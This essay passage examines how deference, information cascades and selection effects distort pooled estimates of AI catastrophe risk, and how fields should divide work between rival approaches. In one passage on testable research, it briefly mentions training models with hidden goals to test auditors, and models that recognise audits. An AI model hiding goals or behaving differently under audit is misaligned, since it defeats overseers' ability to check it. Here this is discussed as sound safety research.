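Averaging reduces error only to the extent that people make different mistakes. If 99 people copy one person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, the average of all 100 is no better than that one person's guess. A researcher whose own estimate is 60% therefore needs to know how many independent judgements went into a pooled estimate of 10%.

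### How a crowd can follow two people

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices, so their own evidence never reaches the group. Two papers from 1992, one by the economist Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, showed that this can happen even among people who reason perfectly and don't care about fitting in. The second paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gives the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper under review. The news makes the referee more likely to reject it, and a third referee who hears of two rejections is even more likely to do so.

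Suppose people choose in turn between work on survival and work on flourishing, and beforehand the two are equally likely to be the better choice. Everyone has studied the question privately and reached a conclusion that has a two-in-three chance of being right. They can see what earlier people chose, but not why. The first person follows their own conclusion, and so does the second if people break ties in favor of their own conclusions.

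If the first two people both choose survival, the third can infer that each privately concluded in its favour. Each conclusion doubles the odds, which makes them 4 to 1. If the third person's own conclusion favours flourishing, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so survival is still the better bet. The third person will therefore choose survival whatever they privately concluded. The fourth person learns nothing from that choice and so faces the same decision as the third, as does everyone after them.

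*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that a cascade begins once one option is two choices ahead. If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first. Two matching choices in a row later in the line don't always start a cascade. If one person chooses survival and the next two choose flourishing, for example, flourishing leads by only one.

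Two people in a row are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so the chance that a cascade is wrong is

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

If each person working alone would be wrong one time in three, a cascade, in which people follow earlier choices whatever they privately conclude, is wrong one time in five. That rate is the same whether three people join the cascade or 10,000. If everyone revealed their private conclusion instead, the majority view among 101 people would be wrong less than once in a thousand. If people break ties by tossing a coin rather than following their own conclusion, two cascades in seven are wrong, which is barely better than ignoring everybody else. The rate is higher because the second person may have agreed with the first only by chance.

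A slightly better-informed person can make the crowd less reliable by giving their judgement first. The second person should then defer to them even if their own conclusion differs, and so should everyone else. The whole crowd ends up relying on one judgement and is wrong almost a third of the time. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, limited this kind of influence by voting in reverse order of seniority. Organisers of a meeting on AI risk could do something similar by collecting everyone's estimate before the best-known person speaks.

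Cascades are also fragile because so little evidence supports them. One public finding as informative as a single person's study would make the next person's choice depend on their own evidence again. A large majority in favour of one kind of work could therefore reverse quickly after modest news.

The same reasoning applies to the funder considering an applicant whom nine other funders have turned down. If each knew of the earlier refusals, the nine refusals may reflect only two independent judgements. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study in which patients awaiting transplants refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

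People who announce probabilities usually avoid a cascade. In the example, the third person would say 89% if their own conclusion favoured survival and 67% if it didn't, so the fourth could tell which conclusion they had reached. (Banerjee's model is an exception because people choose from a continuous range but gain only by picking exactly the right point, so they do better to copy someone exactly than to adjust a little.) A list of p(doom) figures can therefore contain more information than a list of career choices, but only if readers know how much of each figure came from other people.

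### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. They drew balls from one urn without revealing which. Each participant saw a draw privately, then publicly predicted which urn it came from, and earned money for a correct answer. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early predictions made copying rational. In some cascades, a few misleading early draws led to a run of wrong predictions, which continued even when later draws pointed to the correct urn.

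Later experiments suggest that people copy less readily than the theory assumes. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 of them. When participants would have earned more by following others against their own evidence, they usually didn't. The average participant went against their own evidence only if the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above even should have been enough.

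Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) disputed how Weizsäcker had estimated the payoffs. Using an improved measure, they confirmed that participants departed from fully rational behaviour, but by significantly less than Weizsäcker had found, according to FORRT's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, an entry in a database of replications.

The third person in the earlier example faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so Weizsäcker's average participant would be on the verge of copying. If people held out until one option was three choices ahead, only one cascade in nine would be wrong. That would help later people, but a person who held out against a lead of two would be wrong two times in three.

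People's tendency to stick to their own evidence may not protect the AI safety community much, because many people who repeat a p(doom) have no evidence of their own, whereas every participant in the laboratory had seen a ball.

### Counting one opinion several times

Estimates can mislead a group even when nobody simply copies. In an example from Lewis, Adam's own estimate of a claim's probability is 0.8, while Beatrice and Charlie each start at 0.4. The average of these three estimates is 0.53. But Beatrice has already averaged her estimate with Adam's, and reports 0.6. Charlie then averages Adam's 0.8, Beatrice's 0.6 and his own 0.4, and gets 0.6. He has given Adam's estimate half the weight instead of a third, because it already made up half of Beatrice's figure.

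The error doesn't shrink as more people join. Suppose a fourth person's own estimate is also 0.4, and they average it with the three published figures of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. They publish 0.6, and so does everyone after them who starts from 0.4 and averages it with all the earlier figures. With ten people, the published figures average 0.62, although people's own estimates average 0.44.

A confident first speaker could change what a whole field works on. If the first person puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% and the next 99 would each put it at 10% on their own, the average of all 100 estimates should be about 11%. But if each of the 99 in turn publishes the average of their own estimate and all those already published, they will all say 52.5%. With F at 50%, all 100 would choose survival work, although 99 of them would have chosen flourishing work on their own estimates. If the person at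 95% spoke last, they would have almost no effect on the average.

A reader of Lewis's essay simulated a similar process with people guessing a cow's weight one after another. Each guess is a weighted average of the crowd's guesses so far and the person's own observation:

guess = D × crowd average + (1 − D) × own observation.

The crowd still approaches the right answer, unlike in a cascade, but more slowly as D rises. If the first of 100 people guesses alone, the rule implies:

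| Weight on the crowd (D) | First person's share of the final average | Error of the average, relative to one person's | Independent guessers with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 50% | 11% | 15% | 42 |
| 78% | 39% | 40% | 6 |
| 90% | 66% | 66% | 2 |

The simulation also showed a conflict between individual and group accuracy. When members of a crowd gave others' estimates less than about 78% of the weight, any one member would guess more accurately by simply adopting the crowd's average. If everyone did that, the crowd would stop learning. The reader acknowledged that the 78% figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the conflict arises whenever people publish the same figure they act on.

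### Saying where a number came from

To fix this, Lewis proposes that people publish their own estimate but act on their all-things-considered one. If Beatrice says "0.4 by my lights, 0.6 all things considered", Charlie can use the 0.4 to get the correct average of 0.53 and act on that, and nobody has to give up the benefits of deference.

Many people have no estimate of their own. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) asks them to say whose view they have adopted. Clarke suspected that people treat one another's AI timelines (forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive) as separate evidence when all of them may come from the same ten or so people. The community could then become overconfident in an answer just by hearing it repeated. Clarke thought discussions of p(doom) would benefit from the same openness about deference.

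Even a brief account of how someone reached an estimate can be useful. They might say that they put their own numbers into another person's model after half an hour's thought, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. Clarke also suggests asking people how they reached their figures. In a comment on *Broad timelines*, one person gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and added that deferring to other experts wouldn't lengthen this timeline much. Readers can treat that figure as close to an independent estimate.

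People also adopt beliefs from their employers. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, distinguishes deferring to someone because they know better from deferring because they are in charge. An organisation may reasonably ask its staff to plan as if AI were very dangerous, but over time they may come to believe this working assumption. If 50 of them then answer a survey, their director's opinion could count 50 times. Cotton-Barratt wants managers to ask openly for cooperation with a plan without expecting agreement, so that staff can keep their own views.

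These norms work only if people can tell which views are their own. Cotton-Barratt warns that a senior person may be pleased when juniors seem to have reached the same view independently, because the agreement looks like good judgement. Juniors then have a reason to present a borrowed view as their own, and they may even convince themselves that it is.

### Whom people follow on AI

In October 2022, Clarke asked users of two online forums which three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, in order. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the answers of 91 people. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone below these four.

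The number of separate sources is even smaller than the number of names. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments, and some of the people named less often probably deferred to those named more often. However, Clarke also found more variety than expected, and more people who relied on their own view.

Clarke's survey is weak evidence about p(doom). It covered when advanced AI would come, not how dangerous it would be. Anyone could answer it, so the respondents may not be typical. They ranked their sources but didn't say how much weight they gave each one. They may also have exaggerated their independence, because it is embarrassing in these circles to have no view of one's own. One reader suggested that the survey measured whom people claim to defer to.

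Independent sources can be hard to count, as an anecdote from a commenter on Clarke's 2022 post shows. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, and when asked why, they said that smart people they trusted expected it. The commenter talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. The people who repeated it were right to trust Hassabis, but an outsider who counted a dozen separate forecasts would have been far too confident in it.

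Members of the effective altruism movement disagree about how much they defer. *Deference Culture in EA* (Joey, 2022) describes highly involved members who defer on questions as important as their choice of career without investigating them. Kokotajlo replied that members may defer no more than graduate or law students do, and may just be more likely to say so. Stefan Schubert thought many members defer too little, because people tend to put too much weight on their own beliefs. Lewis complained that the movement praises independent thinking but follows a few "thought leaders".

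Schubert and Lewis could both be right. A person may make better decisions by deferring more, while the community's average gets worse because that person no longer contributes a separate judgement. *Dangers of deference* adds that the problem grows if people choose whom to follow by how many followers a person already has. A large following then attracts more followers without new evidence of good judgement.

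Beliefs that pass along a chain of people can also be out of date. Cotton-Barratt points out that if the person at the start of the chain changes their mind, those at the end may not hear of it for a long time. A pooled estimate could include that person's old opinion many times and their current one only once. Cotton-Barratt would prefer a community to defer openly to a single report or prediction market, because everyone could then see that it was one source and notice when it changed.

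### Selection into the field

A group's estimates can be too high or too low even if nobody in it copied anyone else. Suppose 1,000 people study AI risk without talking to one another. A quarter of them put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the rest put it at 5%, so the average is 16%. Half of the more worried people then take jobs in the field, but only a tenth of the others do. The field ends up with 125 people at 50% and 75 at 5%, so its average is 33%.

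Having people publish their own estimates would not correct this, because the 33% is already an average of such estimates. Surveying more people in the field would not correct it either, since they would all have been selected in the same way. A surveyor who knew the rates of entry could correct for them by counting each worried person twice and each of the others ten times, which restores the 16%. In practice nobody knows the rates, but a survey of people who considered the field and chose something else would give some idea of them.

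Employers can also select for particular views. Joey notes that research organisations hire people who already hold them, so their staff may have considered a question less openly than their hours on it suggest.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was puzzled that its figures differed from those of earlier surveys of similar groups. The commenter's best guess was that people with high estimates were overrepresented, or that something about the survey had prompted higher answers than usual.

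Selection can also lower a group's average estimate of the risk. Researchers who decide that advanced AI is too dangerous to build may stop publishing at the main AI conferences, and a survey of people who publish there would then miss them. So AI researchers' average estimate is not a neutral standard for correcting that of safety researchers.

The economist's test gives more weight to people whose estimates rose through research than to people who were worried from the start. This helps account for worried people being more likely to join the field, but it can miss people copying each other's estimates. Someone may move from 1% to 30% over several years mainly because their new colleagues all say 30%. A researcher using the test should ask people what changed their minds as well as how far their estimates moved.

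### How many judgements a pool contains

Statisticians describe shared error by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair of people in a pool of n has the same correlation, and each person is equally accurate, their average is as accurate as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, ten people are worth 3.6 independent ones, 100 are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five. With a correlation of 0.5, even a huge pool is worth only two.

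How strongly people's errors in estimating AI catastrophe are correlated is unknown. The 2022 forecasting tournament suggests that the correlation is well above zero, because superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on the same four questions. People can make the same error without copying each other if they read the same evidence and misjudge it in the same way. But the tournament's median forecast was still much more accurate than a typical individual's, so the forecasters must also have made many different mistakes.

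The safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave estimates from 5% to 95%. This wide range is further evidence against a single cascade in which everyone in the field copied the same two people, but it is consistent with several smaller cascades. Clarke worried that people who mostly talk to one another would converge on similar views for no good reason. That could produce one office where everyone says 5% and another where everyone says 90%.

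If the peers' estimates depend on one another, they count for less against the researcher's 60%, but not by enough to change the choice of work. If the 99 peers at 10% are independent, weighting everyone equally gives 10.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the 99 count as about five independent people, and the result is 19%. If all 99 copied one person, the result is 35%. With F at 50%, the researcher needs a result above 50% to prefer survival work. To get one, the pool would have to count for less than a quarter of one person, and copying can't reduce it that far if the person they copied is as good a judge as the researcher.

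Correlated errors matter more when someone combines groups of different sizes. The mean estimate was 34% among the 59 safety leaders and 16.2% among the 1,321 AI researchers. If we ignore the differences between the questions, counting every respondent equally gives an average of 17%. But if errors within each group are so strongly correlated that each group provides about as much information as five independent respondents, the groups deserve equal weight and the average is 25%. With F at 50%, both averages favour flourishing work, but someone planning staffing across the field would want more people in survival work at 25% than at 17%.

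The researcher's own 60% estimate may also depend on other people. In *Did people say why they deferred to these people?*, a reader of Clarke's results said that even the view of timelines that felt like their own came largely from hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's figures. The reader would have given those forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. Another commenter thought that people often adopt a speaker's conclusion while believing that the technical arguments persuaded them. The arguments they hear may also be one-sided, since a speaker who wants to convince them has little reason to mention the best objections.

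To check, the researcher could work through the steps to catastrophe again, look for the strongest objections to each, and ask what figure they would have reached without hearing anyone else's. Suppose they would have reached 25%, but had unknowingly averaged it with Yudkowsky's 95% to get 60%. With F at 50%, both their own 25% and the pooled estimate favour flourishing work, so they no longer have to choose between the two estimates.

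## Whether a field learns more when its members disagree

Copying makes a pooled estimate less reliable, but deference could harm a field even if the estimate is right. If everyone believes the same thing and acts on it, they may all do the same work and never find out whether something else would have gone better. People who act on minority views might therefore help the field even though most of those views are wrong. Philosophers of science have tested this idea with mathematical models of scientists who choose between rival methods or theories.

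### Why a field should try more than one method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) describes chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can interpret X-ray images, or guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

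Kitcher's argument for splitting the chemists depends on diminishing returns. In one version of the model, the chance that n people find the answer with method i is

pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where pᵢ is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed. If there are N people and method 1 is the better one, the best number to assign to it is

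n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose 100 chemists are trying to find a molecule's structure. With unlimited staff, X-rays have a 60% chance of working and model-building has a 30% chance. Let k, which measures how quickly extra people help, be 0.05. If all 100 use X-rays, they have a 60% chance of finding the structure. If 57 use X-rays and 43 build models, the chance is 83%. But if k is a tenth as large, all 100 should use X-rays, because even the better method is still short of staff. In general, some people should use the worse method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, where p₁ and p₂ are the better and worse methods' chances with unlimited staff and N is the number of people.

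The chemists can reach a good split even if they all think X-rays are the better method. Kitcher imagines a neighbouring country where chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some of them leave the crowded method because they would have fewer rivals in the other one. They settle at 72 on X-rays and 28 on model-building, which gives an 81% chance of success.

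Self-interest works less well if a method needs many people to make any progress, because nobody gains by being the first to switch. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving a whole team at once. A funder could do the same for a neglected kind of AI work by paying for a group instead of a single researcher.

Success at either survival or flourishing work makes the other more valuable, so they are not rival methods for reaching one goal. The reason to have people in both is that returns diminish, as in the earlier staffing example, and this holds even if everyone agrees about the chance of catastrophe. Kitcher's model fits choices within survival work better than the choice between survival and flourishing work. One such choice is whether to try to understand what happens inside an AI model or to try to contain models that nobody understands.

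Kitcher also considers rival theories, only one of which is true. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If they split, they gain a smaller amount, u₂, provided the true theory overcomes its current problems and so settles the dispute. Otherwise they gain nothing. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the two theories, and p the chance that the true one overcomes its problems when enough people work on it. Splitting is then better if

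p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

When the theories stand at 51% and 49%, the right-hand side is only 2% of u₁, so even a small chance of settling the dispute justifies a split. At 60% and 40% it is 20% of u₁, and at 90% and 10% it is 80%. A community that is confident in one theory therefore has much less reason to keep people working on the other. The same is true of a community that must act soon, because u₂ is small if the answer comes too late to use. People who expect transformative AI within a few years should therefore want fewer people working on the less likely theory than those who expect it in decades.

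### How a group can abandon the better option

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) studied one way a group can go wrong even when its members share their evidence honestly. In the model, people called agents choose between two options. Option A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the agents know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each agent starts with a random estimate of the probability that B is better.

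In every round, agents who think B is probably better try it 1,000 times, and the rest use A. Agents then update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. The simulation stops when everyone is nearly certain that B is better or when everyone has switched to A. In the second case, they can't discover their mistake, because nobody is collecting results about B.

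Such mistakes are easy to make when the options are so close. In about 46% of batches of 1,000 tries, B succeeds fewer than 500 times. Suppose three agents try B and each gets 485 successes, about one standard deviation below the expected number. Each batch multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.89, and all three together multiply them by 0.70. If everyone sees all three batches, those who had put the probability that B is better below 59% give up on it. If the three agents see only their own batches, they give up only if they had put it below 53%. Those between 53% and 59% keep trying B, and may later get better results that lead the others to return to it.

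Zollman compared networks in which all agents see each other's results with sparser ones, such as a ring in which each agent sees only the results of two neighbours. Agents in the ring were more likely to settle on the better option but took longer. He later found that stubborn agents could have the same effect. If agents start with strong beliefs, a run of bad luck is less likely to make them all abandon the better option at the same time.

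*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other settings, simulating each at least 10,000 times. With ten agents, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when B's success rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank when there were more agents or when they collected more data in each round. With 100 agents and B at 50.1%, the ring always found the better option, while the full network, in which agents saw everyone's results, found it 99.12% of the time. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the full network took 20, which would be 38 years versus five months if each round lasted a week.

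Limiting communication helps mainly when there are few researchers, little data and not much difference between the options. Flourishing work has few researchers and little data, so it might qualify. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it would be better for people to keep investigating both options and share everything they learn. A field could also require more evidence before it drops an idea. Either approach guards against an early mistake without hiding good data.

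Sparse networks have another drawback if some members are trying to persuade the others instead of learning. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model with such biased agents in which better-connected groups did better. This matters for AI because companies that sell models have an interest in convincing people that their safety methods work. A researcher with few outside contacts would find it harder to learn that other people's tests had gone badly.

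### Changing one's belief without changing one's work

In Zollman's model, agents always use whichever option they think is better, so a change of belief can immediately change what they test. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues separated belief from the choice of what to test. Their agents share results, as Zollman's do, but then also share their probabilities and can move towards their peers' views. This movement made the group less successful when agents tested only the option they thought most likely to succeed, but not when they also explored other options.

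In an earlier model by the philosopher Igor Douven, groups learn more slowly when members move towards one another's opinions, but they end up closer to the truth. Justin and colleagues object that in Douven's model everyone gathers evidence in the same way, whatever they believe. They also point out that a scientist can suspend judgement about a hypothesis because a peer disagrees, yet keep collecting evidence on it.

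This is the most useful of the modelling results for the researcher whose own estimate is 60%. Adopting the pooled estimate makes the field less varied only if people then abandon every project that the pooled estimate doesn't favour.

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks make the more general claim that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. They judge a rule for choosing among options by whether someone who follows it becomes ever more likely to choose the best option over time.

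Suppose each scientist has a favourite theory. At stage n they test their favourite with probability 1/n, and otherwise test whichever theory has done best so far. A scientist working alone under this rule may never test the best theory, because it may be neither their favourite nor the one with the best early results. But in a connected group where every theory is somebody's favourite, someone keeps testing the best one, and news of its success eventually reaches everyone. The rule works because the scientists are biased but still change their minds when the evidence is strong enough.

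Scientists who share results can also end up learning less than one who works alone. A lone scientist who tries a random theory in round n with probability 1/n will keep exploring forever, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Suppose two scientists share their results, and each explores less because the other's work doubles the data. If each explores with probability 1/n², each expects to make only 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, random tries in total, and both can get stuck on a poor theory. AI researchers who assume that somebody else is checking the unpopular ideas could make the same mistake.

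The thesis fails under a stricter standard, which requires a rule to lead a scientist to the best option whatever their neighbours do. A group whose members all follow such rules will also succeed. These results also describe what happens if inquiry continues forever, and a rule that succeeds eventually may be useless to a field with ten years to get something right.

Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that the thesis is true in theory but doubt that irrational members explain the success of real groups. They prefer explanations based on cooperation, and reinterpret information cascades in those terms. A researcher who tests an unpopular idea for the field's benefit might also be cooperating, and needn't be irrational or overconfident.

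### What survival and flourishing work can learn

Agents in these models see many successes and failures before they have to settle on an option. Nobody can learn the chance of an existential catastrophe that way, because a year without one is weak evidence, and after one happens it is too late to use the result. Researchers get no feedback on F either, because nobody alive today will see how good the long-run future is. If one group of researchers acts on a 60% estimate and another on a 10% estimate, their work alone won't show which group was right.

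Members of a field can learn more about tractability, which Forethought could only guess at when it compared the two kinds of work. Alignment researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal, then see whether auditors find it. People working on AI character can ask a developer to change how it trains a model, then see whether the model behaves differently in unfamiliar situations. People who want rules for resources in space can see whether any government adopts their proposals. These tests have limits, since a method that catches a weak model may fail on one that can recognise an audit, and a law may not last. But they produce evidence within years, mostly for people who try the work.

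A simple example shows how much such a trial could be worth. Suppose 100 people can each produce one unit of value a year from survival work. They think there is a 30% chance that flourishing work is tractable, in which case each person could produce two units a year from it. Otherwise it produces nothing. Its expected value is 0.6 units, so all 100 choose survival work. If five of them instead spend two years on flourishing work, and that is long enough to settle whether it is tractable, the results depend on how much time the field has:

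| Years available | Expected cost of the trial | Expected gain afterwards | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | 30 | 26 |
| 10 | 4 | 240 | 236 |

The gain comes from the 30% chance that everyone moves to flourishing work after the trial. It would be smaller if returns diminished or the trial's result were misleading. Even so, a small group can be worth far more to the field than its own output, provided the others will respond to what it finds.

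Nobody in the example has a reason to run the trial if they think only about their own output, but a person who believes that flourishing work is probably tractable would run it without being asked. This is the best argument for letting people act on minority beliefs. But a funder could get the same benefit by paying five people to try, and could choose an idea that nobody had tested. Unusual beliefs are a less reliable way to fill gaps, because the people who hold them may all want to work on the same thing.

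For the researcher at 60%, the argument from variety can even favour deference. With F at 50%, deferring would move them from survival work, which already has most of the people, to flourishing work, where the field would probably learn more from one more person. Within survival work, though, their pessimism might be useful, because someone who expects current alignment methods to fail is more likely to look for the conditions under which they fail, or to try an approach that doesn't depend on them.

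Some ideas are too dangerous to test this way. In Zollman's model, an agent who chooses badly fails a few more times. If an AI company tests an unproven way of controlling a very powerful system and the method fails, the whole world could be harmed. The unilateralist's curse applies to experiments like that, however much people would learn from them.

### Explorers and decision-makers

Gregory Lewis, who argues that people should act on the pooled estimate, accepts that a community would stagnate if everyone in it deferred. People who defer would be depending on the work of others who examined the arguments, collected evidence and sometimes found that the experts were wrong. Lewis compares this to investing in index funds, which works only because other investors study individual companies and help set their share prices.

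Lewis thinks people can build their own model of a problem and argue for it without giving up modesty, as long as they believe, all things considered, that the consensus is more likely to be right. This can still be worthwhile because, if many people each follow a different lead, one of them may find a better answer. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who describes this as a "worker ant" role. Sumner looks for the truth independently of the standard view in macroeconomics, but says that anyone with dictatorial power should carry out the consensus policy instead of their own.

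Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, gives a related reason to keep one's own way of judging evidence even if a group's is better. He imagines a permanent jury of 99 people who each weigh evidence differently and vote without discussing the case. If each juror is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A juror could try to apply all 99 standards before voting, but at five minutes each that would take more than eight hours. More importantly, the majority is reliable because jurors apply their own standards. Each juror can vote by their own standard and still trust the verdict more than their own vote.

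A contributor to an online discussion about deference in effective altruism drew a similar distinction between decision-makers and explorers. Decision-makers allocate money or labour, so they need accurate beliefs and should defer whenever others know more. Explorers look for ideas that the community has missed, so they should think differently from everyone else and coordinate with other explorers to search in different places. Explorers can make many mistakes that others avoid, as long as they are right about something important that others get wrong. The contributor added that nobody plays only one role.

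A researcher choosing between survival and flourishing work is allocating years of labour, much as a funder allocates money, so they should give the pooled estimate the weight a decision-maker would. Once they have chosen a field, they can explore, and may do more good by following an idea that most colleagues reject. A funder can also pay for work based on a 60% estimate without adopting that estimate for the rest of the budget. Lewis thinks that even people known for being right against the consensus are usually wrong when they oppose it, though they are right more often than chance. Their ideas can be worth investigating long before anyone should base a policy on them.

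Lewis is less sure that people can keep the two kinds of belief apart. He suspects that most people couldn't spend their lives on an idea they expected to fail, and that researchers may need to be overconfident to make great discoveries. The contributor who distinguished the roles also doubted that people could maintain the separation for long. Lewis suggests instead dividing the work between overconfident people who look for new ideas and well-calibrated people who judge them. He regards the overconfidence as a drawback that the community should limit.

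Doubt is probably less of a problem for people working to prevent AI catastrophe in general than for people working on a particular theory. Firefighters can work hard without expecting a fire today, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% has good reason to take it seriously. It is harder to spend ten years on one alignment method while believing that it rests on a mistake.

A field needs half-hearted work on an idea only when almost nobody is testing it. In the example based on Kitcher's model, the hundredth chemist to use X-rays raises the chance of success by only 0.02 percentage points. The same person would add 1.5 points as the first to build models, or 0.15 points at a tenth of their usual effort. But at the best split, 57 to 43, one more person adds about the same to either method, so anyone who would work less hard on model-building should stay with X-rays.

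Explorers who become overconfident can still mislead the people who rely on them. If researchers come to believe in a feared route to catastrophe because they have spent years studying it, their estimates will rise without new evidence, and so will any average that includes them. To limit this, a funder could have outsiders decide whether to continue the project, using stopping conditions the researchers agreed to at the start.
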